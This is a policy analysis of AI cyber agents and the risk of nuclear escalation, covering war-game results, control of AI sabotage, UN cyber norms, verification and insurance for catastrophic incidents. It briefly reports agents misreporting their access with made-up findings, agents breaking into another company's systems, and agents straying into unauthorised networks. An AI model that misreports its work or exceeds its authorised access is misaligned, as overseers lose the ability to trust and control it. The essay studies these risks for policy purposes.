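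Officials have also been cautious about launching cyberattacks in crisis games, many because they thought a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. The US Naval War College ran six such games between 2011 and 2016 with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional attacks had begun. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, players were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack.

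Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, rejects the idea that cyber operations offer a safe way out of a crisis. Nearly all the evidence of restraint comes from ordinary rivalry between states, not from military crises, and when Fischerkeller wrote, no two nuclear-armed peers had used cyber operations against each other in one.

Researchers offer several explanations for the restraint. Most cyberattacks do damage that the victim can repair. According to War on the Rocks, rivals fear retaliation and seem to share a rough sense of how far they can go. A government can also keep quiet about an attack to avoid having to respond. Researchers writing in Just Security add that people have run the operations, so they could pause or abandon one that was going wrong. These researchers doubt that AI agents will end the restraint, but they expect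 agents to make attacks on military systems more frequent and to fail in ways that people understand less well.

### Cyber operations in recent wars

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, cyber operations helped conventional forces but didn't replace them. Caracas briefly lost power as American forces arrived in January 2026. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the outage to a cyber operation, but notes that special forces still had to do the main work. Just Security says cyber operations also supported the American campaign against Iran that year, but gives no details.

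During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a group that analysts link to Israel claimed to have destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah. The group also took about $90 million from an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange and made the money unrecoverable. A month earlier, during fighting between India and Pakistan, Pakistani media claimed that a cyberattack had disabled 70% of India's power grid. India denied this. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so even a false claim could have been dangerous if leaders had believed it.

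Russia's war in Ukraine is the clearest example of what has limited cyberattacks. Russian attacks became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion because the operators had used up their prepared tools. Ukraine repaired much of the damage quickly. Russian hackers then turned mostly to gathering intelligence for missile and drone attacks, and to influencing opinion.

Little is publicly known about AI's role in these events. Neither Just Security nor Bahrami and colleagues attribute the operations in Venezuela or Iran to an AI agent. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could strike nuclear-related sites, and adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. It is unclear whether "such an attack" means any strike on a nuclear-related site or only one that used AI. Either way, the phrase describes a physical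 strike, so it is not evidence of AI's role in cyber operations.

Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI will remove the limits that Russia ran into. They compare how often an attacker can strike with how quickly the victim can recover. If engineers need six hours to restore a power grid, an attacker who can bring it down once a day leaves people with power for 18 hours out of 24. If AI lets the attacker strike every seven hours, people have power for only one hour in seven, and the effect of these temporary outages starts to resemble that of bombing.

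This would undermine the first explanation for restraint, since governments have tolerated cyberattacks partly because the damage was small. But it assumes that engineers keep restoring the grid without closing the attacker's way in. Two of the paper's authors also work for Dreadnode, which builds offensive AI agents, so they may be inclined to think highly of such agents.

### Five ways AI could raise the risk

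AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide how to respond to an intrusion. Investigators usually need time to work out who is behind it and what it is for, but an AI agent can switch from copying files to disabling a system in seconds. Leaders may then rely on AI to interpret the evidence. The Arms Control Association warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

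Schneider describes a related problem in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). As a young officer in South Korea, Schneider watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. A more experienced colleague knew which sensors malfunctioned at certain times of day, so they could ignore one false track and still trust the rest. Schneider thinks an officer with today's much larger mix of sensors would have to believe everything or nothing. But AI could also save time. Hugging Face used it to finish days of analysis in hours, and a government could do the same.

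Agents would also increase the number of operations by easing the shortage of skilled people that held Russia back, and each additional operation is another chance for something to go wrong. If one operation in 1,000 causes a serious crisis, a state that runs 100 a year has about a 10% chance of at least one crisis that year, and a state that runs 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The risk per operation might fall as intrusions became routine and governments attached less significance to them. That seems plausible in peacetime but much less so when armies are mobilising.

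Attackers may also become harder to identify. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020), officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Today criminals and state-sponsored groups can run the same attack software on the same open-weight models, so their methods reveal less about who they are. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder. Even mild retaliation against the wrong country could start an exchange of attacks.

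Even if investigators trace an agent to its owner, they may not know whether anyone ordered what it did. Suppose an army loses control of an agent, which then disables a rival country's power company. The army could truthfully say that nobody ordered the attack, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. The agent's records might show which was true, but few militaries would hand them to a rival, and the rival might think they were fake. The state is legally responsible in both cases, but the victim's leaders still wouldn't know whether another attack was coming. This is the newest of the five problems, since a human hacking team rarely attacks a power company without knowing it.

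Finally, an operation can have wider effects than anyone intended. Fischerkeller lists the usual causes: the target is too complex to predict, the software spreads, or physical damage cascades from a small local grid to a regional one. Planners can estimate how often a bomb will miss, but they usually can't test a cyber weapon on the real target. An AI agent adds to this uncertainty by choosing its own route. Governments would sort out an accident in calm times, but in a crisis they may think it was deliberate.

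Political scientists have found that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to reduce the other two. AI may well give attackers more speed and intensity before it gives them more control, which would be the order most likely to lead to accidental war.

### Networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

A country uses its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to detect a nuclear attack and send orders to its nuclear forces. Some of these systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. Acton reports that the United States has communications and early-warning systems that serve both, and that Russia and China may too. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain also has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

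Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war, and one plants an AI agent in the other's satellite ground station to delay orders to that state's navy. The station also relays orders to missile submarines. The defender finds the agent but can't tell which orders it was meant to block. The attacker considers the operation a modest step in a naval war, but the defender sees a possible attempt to disarm it.

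Spying can cause the same alarm. Each side has a good defensive reason to watch the other's nuclear forces, especially in a crisis, because it wants to know whether a launch is coming. But finding a spy program in its nuclear networks is more alarming for a country than spotting a satellite overhead, because it shows that the country's defences have failed and that the intruder could use the same flaw to attack.

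The likely reaction depends on the country. Acton thinks China or Russia might fear losing the ability to retaliate, which would create pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive. But its missile defences depend on early-warning data, so American leaders might conclude that someone who tampered with the data was about to launch missiles. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on early-warning systems.

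A suspected cyberattack could lead to war even if no intrusion took place. Leaders who believe a rival's hackers can stay hidden may blame a cyberattack for a failure caused by an old component. Stories about brilliant AI hackers could make this mistake more common.

A cyberattack is unlikely to switch off a country's nuclear forces. Countries have several separate ways to send orders, so Acton expects such an attack to be a "pause button" at best. But in a crisis, the beliefs of the leaders on each side are what matter, and the best evidence on those beliefs comes from a war game.

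In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players, in 115 teams, play the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country in a mild crisis and then a severe one. The researchers told some teams that they had an exploit that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for a time, and told some that the enemy had the same exploit against them.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, mild crisis | Used the exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
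|---|---|---|---|
| Had the exploit, not vulnerable | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the exploit, vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No exploit, vulnerable | 28% | – | 0% |
| No exploit, not vulnerable | 28% | – | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made players more careful, although many researchers had expected vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear. Confidence in the exploit made players aggressive. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the severe crisis.

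If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 500 times. The gap between 21% and 11% is much weaker evidence because it rests on a few teams. The game also described a far better exploit than any state is likely to have, lacked a live opponent, and included many players who were not officials.

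The result is still worrying because AI could give commanders more exploits and more confidence in them. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the model's reports overstated its access and sometimes included made-up findings. A commander who believed a similar report about an enemy's nuclear network might order an attack that had no chance of disarming the enemy.

Acton wants the president personally to approve any American operation that would directly affect another country's nuclear systems, and to be given at least one alternative that avoids them. That is sensible, but it works only if planners know where the operation will go. An AI agent that finds its own route could enter a nuclear system without anyone having decided that it should. To prevent this, its operators would need to block its access to those networks in advance, but they may not know which networks to block because foreign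 governments keep that secret.

### What should a leader do at 14%?

Suppose a country finds an intruder in a network that carries nuclear orders. Its analysts estimate from experience that 5% of such intrusions are preparation for an attack and the rest are espionage. They then find that the intruder's software can delete data. They expect such software in 90% of intrusions that are preparation for an attack, but also in 30% of espionage cases.

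Of 1,000 intrusions, 50 would prepare for an attack, and 45 of those would include the deletion tool. The other 950 would be espionage, and 285 of those would include it. The probability that an intrusion with the tool is preparation for an attack is therefore 45 out of 330, or about 14%. That is nearly triple the 5% before the tool was discovered, but espionage is still about six times as likely.

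The leader should not retaliate at 14%. If a mistaken strike would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent, a strike makes sense only when it is more than 50% likely to be justified. The threshold for a nuclear strike should be far higher, because the other side would probably strike back. A country whose submarines can retaliate later also loses little by waiting.

But 14% is too high to ignore. The leader should isolate the network, move nuclear orders to a separate system and look for the same intruder elsewhere. These steps have little downside and still make sense if the intruder was only spying. The leader could also ask the other government directly about the intrusion. Putting nuclear forces on alert is riskier, because the rival may notice and take it as preparation for an attack.

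A second independent sign of equal strength would raise the probability to about 32%, and a third to about 59%. But three warnings from one AI system reading the same data may amount to a single warning, and a leader who counts them separately could wrongly conclude that an attack is more likely than not.

The starting assumption matters just as much. If the analysts had assumed before the discovery that 30% of intrusions were preparation for an attack, as they might in the middle of a war, finding the same deletion tool would raise the probability to about 56%. AI could also make the evidence less useful. If spies start using general-purpose agents that can delete data as easily as copy it, and the tool turns up in 60% of espionage cases, finding it would raise the probability only from the original 5% to about 7%. That would cause fewer false alarms but make a real attack easier to miss.

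### An automated dead hand

The Soviet Union built a "dead hand", a system that would let its nuclear forces retaliate even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders. The system reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) argue for an American version because they doubt that the president would have time to order retaliation after a surprise attack. The cyber version that Dubber and Lazar describe would instead release an AI agent against the enemy's power, fuel and water supplies.

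The case for a dead hand is that an enemy gains nothing by attacking the leaders first. Leaders who know that retaliation is certain may also feel less pressure to launch early on a doubtful warning. Some teams in Schneider's war game turned to the idea unprompted when they learned their nuclear networks were vulnerable.

The obvious danger of an automatic retaliation system is a false trigger. An earthquake or a cut undersea cable could isolate a small country from the internet, and a third party could isolate it deliberately. Even a 1% chance of a false trigger each year would add up to about 18% over 20 years. Supporters can answer that the system could require several independent signs, such as explosions and the loss of all contact with the leaders, plus the agreement of a human crew. These safeguards would help a great deal, but each extra condition makes retaliation less certain, and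 a human crew makes the system less automatic.

Using an AI cyber agent as a deterrent also raises two problems that a nuclear missile in a silo does not. A country has to convince its enemies that the agent exists and works, but an enemy that learns enough to be convinced can look for the flaw the agent exploits and patch it. The agent would probably also need access to foreign networks in peacetime, and a rival that found it there could reasonably fear an attack.

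An aggressor could use a dead hand too. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening automatic nuclear use if NATO intervened. A dead hand adds danger and little benefit for a country with submarines that can survive a first strike. Smaller states without such forces have a stronger motive to build one, but probably less money to test it.

### Sabotage of a rival's AI projects

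In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose another kind of deterrence. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability could gain permanent dominance or lose control of the AI, so rivals would act to stop it. Rivals could first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

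Critics object that nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes dangerous enough to sabotage. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look ordinary until late in its development, even to its owner. OpenAI needed weeks of testing to decide whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level. A rival with only partial intelligence might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

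Sabotage may also cause only a delay, since a company can restore its model from a backup. The Stuxnet virus, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and showed the operators false readings so that they wouldn't find the cause. It didn't start a war, which counts in favour of the proposal. But Iran rebuilt, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

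The target might also respond with force. Armed forces and hospitals now depend on frontier models, so a government could treat an attack on a leading developer's data centres as an attack on the country. The threat of sabotage gives developers a reason to hide their projects, spread them over many sites and finish them quickly, which would make the projects harder for anyone to monitor.

Supporters reply that deterrence has often worked without precise lines, and that states could make theirs clearer by saying what they would not tolerate. They also argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a theory about it, and that a known series of limited steps is better than a sudden decision to bomb. Even a few months' delay could help if governments used it to negotiate.

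The proposal is more convincing as a prediction of what frightened states will do than as a plan for stability. Mutual assured destruction lasted because neither side could protect itself from the other's missiles. AI developers, however, can improve their security, perhaps with help from their own models, so the side that secured its data centres first would escape the threat while its rival remained exposed. States would also have to maintain hidden access to each other's data centres in peacetime to keep the option of sabotage open. A developer that discovered an intruder would, like the analysts in the nuclear example, struggle to tell spying from preparation for sabotage, because software that can copy a model can often destroy it too.

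## Could states agree on limits?

States are unlikely to ban AI agents built for cyberattacks, mainly because nobody could check whether a government had kept its promise. They could more easily agree to leave certain targets alone, such as hospitals, or to warn other countries about an agent that has escaped control. The only global standards written for state behaviour in cyberspace are eleven voluntary norms from 2015, which are weaker than either agreement would be and predate such agents.

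### The eleven norms and their record

Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote the norms for the UN, and the General Assembly endorsed them the same year. Under three of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone, help fight online crime, respect human rights, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure and report vulnerabilities.

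The norm on critical infrastructure covers only activity that breaks international law and "intentionally" does damage. If a military's AI agent entered a power company's network by mistake, its government could say it had kept to the norm. A government could say the same about hackers who hide in a water utility's network without yet doing damage, as American intelligence agencies say the Volt Typhoon group has done.

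States have also ignored the norms when it suited them. In December 2015, months after the experts finished, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Britain saying in July that Russian intelligence had recently tried to attack Poland's energy system, which could have left up to 500,000 people without electricity in winter.

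The next day Russia called such accusations fabricated. Iran accused the United States and Israel of launching more than 100 cyberattacks a day on its infrastructure during the fighting in February. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, the American delegate condemned attacks on critical infrastructure and then told Iran, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing."

The norms still give victims a shared standard to appeal to. The EU (2026) cited them that week when it explained new sanctions on Russian companies and individuals. The public record probably understates the norms' effect, since attacks they deterred would not appear in it. But it is hard to argue that they restrain a government that badly wants to attack.

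### The permanent UN mechanism

Until 2025 the UN discussed cyber security in temporary groups, which spent much of their time arguing about what should replace them. Their permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on helping countries build their defences, were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. The mechanism runs in five-year cycles, each ending with a review conference.

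The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that states also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single state could block an organisation without giving a reason. Some of those organisations run networks or respond to attacks, so the diplomats lost access to people who know how AI agents behave in practice.

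Many delegations in July described AI as a growing threat, and Switzerland and Greece mentioned autonomous tools or operations. Türkiye made the most concrete proposals. It suggested shared risk assessments, voluntary safeguards for highly capable models, rules on access to the most sensitive capabilities, structured sharing of information about AI-enabled incidents, and closer links with other AI talks. Switzerland saw no need for new norms, because the existing ones apply to any technology.

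EU Cyber Direct argues instead that autonomy strains norms written for operations directed by people. Switzerland is right about targets, since a hospital deserves the same protection whoever or whatever attacks it. But the norms don't require a government to warn anyone when it loses control of an agent. They only call for it to respond if a victim asks for help, and the victim may not know whom to ask.

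### Votes and summits on military AI

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 but now voted no, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

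The resolution's main practical result was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind. Klare (2026) reports that it dealt mainly with AI in military targeting and decision-making, and that the United States did not attend.

The Assembly also demanded that people keep control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those that use AI. A United Nations press release records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. All but Russia had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so those three probably objected to the UN text more than to the principle. The resolution covers control of a country's own nuclear systems and doesn't prohibit hacking into another country's.

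Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support from the largest military powers has shrunk. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023, but China declined to endorse the second summit's document in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, but the United States and China did not. The A Coruña principles cover human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. They are general enough to apply to cyber agents, but a government could sign them without changing how it uses those agents.

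### Why the weapons talks leave out software

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that covers weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks have focused on machines that choose and kill people. Dubber and Lazar trace this focus to the ethical debate behind the talks, in which philosophers asked whether anyone could be held responsible when a robot kills, and whether it is degrading to be killed by a machine. Campaigners and the Red Cross took up these questions. A program that shuts down a waterworks may kill more people than an armed drone, but it was easy to overlook because it never selects a person to kill.

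Governments have reinforced this by holding separate talks on weapons, cyber operations and AI. An AI agent that attacks computer networks falls partly under all three, so negotiators in each set of talks have a reason to leave it to another.

| Talks | Latest meeting | Treatment of AI in cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Geneva, November 2026 | Concentrates on physical weapons |
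| UN Global Mechanism | New York, July 2026 | Discusses AI as a threat, but several states don't want it to make AI rules |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | Geneva, July 2026 | Covers only non-military AI |
| UN exchange on military AI | Geneva, June 2026 | Covers military AI in general, without the United States |
| REAIM | A Coruña, February 2026 | General principles for all military AI |

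In July, New Zealand, Estonia and Switzerland warned the Global Mechanism against duplicating other AI talks. Avoiding duplication is sensible when diplomats are busy, but no other talks cover military cyber agents in any detail. Egriselda López of El Salvador could help, because she is the Global Mechanism's first chair and also co-chairs the Global Dialogue.

Adding software to the weapons talks would probably not speed up agreement. Their review conference in November ended without settling whether negotiations on binding rules would begin, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The Global Mechanism is a better place to discuss software, since its delegates already work on cyber operations.

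### Where the main governments stand

The United States wants countries to follow the eleven norms and opposes any new treaty. Its delegate said in July that a binding agreement was "impossible" while some members were attacking others. That argument is weak by itself, since countries usually negotiate arms control with rivals who threaten them. The stronger version is that a treaty nobody can verify would restrain only the countries that keep it. The delegate did not mention AI in the US national statement on threats, though many other countries had raised it.

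China says it wants new rules. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published during the July session, declares that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure through cyber means. It also calls for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models. A ban on sabotage could still allow states to spy, or to hide in a network until a war. The paper's list of protected infrastructure includes the defence industry, which other armed forces would consider a legitimate wartime target.

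In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Given the journal's standing, the essay is a useful sign of what Chinese officials may now discuss openly. But it does not commit China to anything, and officials who worry about losing control of AI may still reject limits on their own military.

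Russia asks for a binding treaty, UN-run cyber exercises and a better directory of emergency contacts, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information-security association. In July it also complained that big technology companies, including AI developers, now work openly for intelligence agencies. The NSA's reported work with Anthropic gives this complaint some support, but the EU accuses Russia's security services of hiring private companies for their own attacks. Russia has also avoided discussing military AI when it could have raised the subject. It voted against the 2025 resolution and left military uses out of its own AI resolution, which a UN committee approved in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

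The EU and Britain prefer to enforce the existing norms by imposing sanctions and publicly blaming violators. Australia agrees that existing law and norms are the right tools, but it worries that AI will also help attackers choose targets for physical strikes (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Australian Statement on Existing and Potential Threats* (2026)). These allies share the United States' opposition to a Russian-style treaty, but they want the UN to keep discussing AI, which the United States does not.

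The United States and China have sometimes done better in private. In 2015 they agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets through hacking. The security company FireEye later found fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun about a year before the deal, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted to keep, which is probably why they could agree even without a means of verification.

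### The case against a ban

Dubber and Lazar think military cyber agents could cause a catastrophe, but they oppose relying on a ban. Offensive tools are cheap compared with nuclear weapons, and a government can deny using them. They also give small countries unusual power over large ones, so small countries would give up the most by signing. Code also spreads more easily than uranium, and a ban would not bind criminals. Dubber and Lazar add that a ban could make defenders complacent, leading governments to spend less on protecting their networks.

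Verification is the hardest problem. Inspectors can count a country's missiles without making them less dangerous, but an inspector who sees an exploit learns which flaw it uses, and the exploit is worth little once the software's maker patches that flaw. A government would therefore have to destroy much of its arsenal's value to show what was in it. Inspectors also couldn't tell whether the government had more exploits on a laptop in another building.

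Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating, but not so much that it exposes a country's weaknesses to its rival. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both conditions. Cyber tools seem to be an extreme case. Tobias Burgers and David Robinson discussed limits on them in *Keep Dreaming* (2018).

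AI adds a further difficulty because it would be hard to define what is banned. A company can test its own network with the same agent that a military uses to break into someone else's. Banning the agent would take away a good defensive tool, and if states banned only its use for attack, the limit would depend on the intentions of whoever runs it.

History also gives reason to doubt unverified bans. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

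### Limits that are easier to check

These objections are strongest against limits on tools. A limit on targets can be monitored without inspecting any state's arsenal, because the victim can see the violation. If a hospital's systems fail, its staff notice within minutes, and investigators can study what happened. The law of war likewise protects hospitals without requiring weapons inspections.

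The difficulty then becomes proving who carried out an attack. Russia dismisses accusations against it, citing a lack of evidence, and governments are often reluctant to publish evidence that would reveal their own spying. AI could make attackers harder to identify if many of them use the same models. Even so, investigators can sometimes identify an attacker after months of work, whereas an inspector might never find a hidden exploit.

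Clusters for training frontier models are also difficult to hide from satellites or from anyone watching the electricity grid, because they can draw well over 100 megawatts. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what such a cluster is doing. Its chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, and inspectors would later test whether the training run the owner declared could have produced that snapshot.

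Inspecting chip records is much more likely to detect the secret training of a model than the secret use of one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and inspectors check the records of 60 chosen at random. If the owner secretly used 500 chips to train a model, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one. If the owner used 64 chips to run a copy of the open-weight model Kimi K3 for an attack, the chance falls to about 32%. A military could also put those 64 chips in an ordinary office building, where nobody would inspect them.

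Inspecting data centres could therefore help slow the development of much more capable agents if the United States and China both agreed to it. It would do little about agents that run on models people already have.

### Narrower measures

A promise of **no operations against NC3** would prevent the most dangerous misunderstandings and benefit every nuclear power. It would have to cover spying as well as damage, which intelligence agencies would resist. The victim would also probably keep any breach secret. Still, two governments could begin with matching public statements, which need no treaty. They could instruct their agents to avoid named organisations, such as a nuclear command, without revealing which networks those organisations use. The promise would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an agent could still enter a shared system by mistake.

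One possible limit is **a ban on cyber operations against hospitals**. Existing norms support this, and the EU, Germany and Ireland want the Global Mechanism's smaller groups to discuss protecting healthcare. Criminals are a large part of the problem. In 2025 a ransomware attack forced Tonga's hospitals back to pen and paper, and Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a criminal group. A useful agreement would also require governments to act against such groups on their own territory.

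The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem" that software can read, which would mark medical systems. States could require their AI agents to check for the emblem before doing anything destructive. The emblem might have protected the oxygen supplier in the invented case about the law of war, if suppliers qualified for it. Criminals could also use it to find hospitals, although most hospitals are already easy to find.

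**Human authorisation.** If states agreed that a person must approve every attack, outsiders could not see whether anyone had. The requirement works better as a national rule that courts, inspectors or legislators can enforce. Governments could still tell each other what their rules are, so that rivals would at least know what kind of accident to expect.

**Notice of an escaped agent.** States could agree to warn each other if a cyber agent escapes, and to report when it escaped, how it spreads and how to recognise and stop it. Two nuclear agreements are good precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents.

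A government would be reluctant to send an early warning, because it would be admitting to an operation and revealing the flaws its agent exploits. But an early warning is more believable than a later denial. Suppose a country finds an agent in its power grid and thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. A denial would hardly change that estimate. But suppose governments would send an early warning in 80% of accidents and fake one in only 10% of deliberate attacks, because a warning helps the victim stop the agent. A warning would then raise the probability of an accident from 50% to about 89%.

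The main weakness of a duty to give notice is that the operator has to detect the escape first. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. States would also need a duty to monitor, and a government that fears embarrassment may prefer not to monitor closely. Even so, the duty to give notice is the most valuable new measure on the list, because it deals with a danger that the 2015 norms don't cover and helps the sender as well as the victim.

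**Hotlines.** States also need a way to deliver warnings. By July 2025 more than 115 states had joined the UN's directory of contacts for cyber emergencies, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025). The United States and Russia set up a cyber channel in 2013 through the centres they use for nuclear messages, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning got through, although it didn't settle the dispute. Russia complained in July 2026 that the countries accusing it had not used the UN directory. The EU wants states to put existing measures of this kind into practice early (CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026)). Regular drills would be an easy start, because an untested number may not work in a crisis and the person who answers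 may be unfamiliar with AI agents.

**Shared incident reports.** In July, Türkiye came closer than any other government to asking for shared incident reports, with its proposal on AI-enabled incidents. Brazil also supported a shared repository of threats and common terminology. Common terminology matters because incident counts mean little until countries agree on what to count. Albania, for example, reported more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026 but only nine confirmed incidents.

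Governments won't publish reports on their own secret operations, but they could start with civilian cases, including failed safety tests at AI companies, and with attacks on their own infrastructure. Hugging Face's public account helped connect its break-in to OpenAI, and the companies' later reports showed other developers what to look for. The UN could collect similar reports, with victims' names removed if necessary, without requiring anyone to accept a new rule. The mechanism's consensus requirement could still delay this, but Türkiye and a few like-minded countries could first exchange reports among themselves.

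## How can a country prepare for a catastrophic cyber incident?

A country can prepare by ensuring that power, water, hospitals and payments can keep going for a while without their usual computers, and by practising how to restore those computers. It should also decide in advance who will be in charge and who will pay for the damage. Insurance works for everyday cybercrime but can't cover the largest losses. Past attacks on infrastructure were mostly brief and local, so nobody knows how likely a far worse one is.

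### Why rare, enormous losses are different

If a country faces a 1% chance each year of a cyber incident that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost is $10 billion a year. Ordinary cybercrime that reliably costs $10 billion a year has the same expected cost, but firms can budget for it and insurers can price it.

An insurer that collected $10 billion a year to cover a rare $1 trillion incident would need a century to save the full amount. There would be about a 10% chance of the incident happening within the first ten years, when the insurer had saved at most $100 billion. For comparison, all the property and casualty insurance sold in the United States in 2024 brought in $1.06 trillion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

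Expected cost also leaves out some of the harm. A shop that loses a week's sales to criminals can borrow from its bank and buy from another supplier. If the bank and the suppliers have failed too, it can do neither. A long failure of power or hospitals would also kill people.

Past experience is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophic cyber incident. If the yearly chance were 1%, a country would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. At 5%, it would still have a 36% chance. Twenty years without an incident is therefore consistent with either figure, but for an incident that would cost $1 trillion, the expected cost is $10 billion a year at 1% and $50 billion a year at 5%.

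Private companies also have too little reason to prevent these losses. A measure that cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 1% to 0.5% would be worth at least $5 billion a year to the country. But suppose the power company that would have to pay for it would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion. To its owners, the measure is worth only 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million a year. If it costs $1 billion a year, the company will sensibly refuse, and the country will be worse off unless the government requires the measure or helps pay for it.

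### Shared software and the limits of insurance

American insurers handle everyday cyber losses fairly well. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that they collected about $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025, and that prices kept falling even though claims rose by 20%.

Insurance depends on customers having their losses at different times. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million, can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely get more than 20 claims. But if all the customers use the same program, and the 1% is the chance that someone attacks all of them through it, the insurer will owe $10 billion in a year when that happens, even though the average cost is still $100 million a year.

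Real customers are fairly close to the second case. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate rented cloud computing. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, can't spread this risk either, because their clients' customers all depend on the same technology. In July 2024, even without an attacker, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide.

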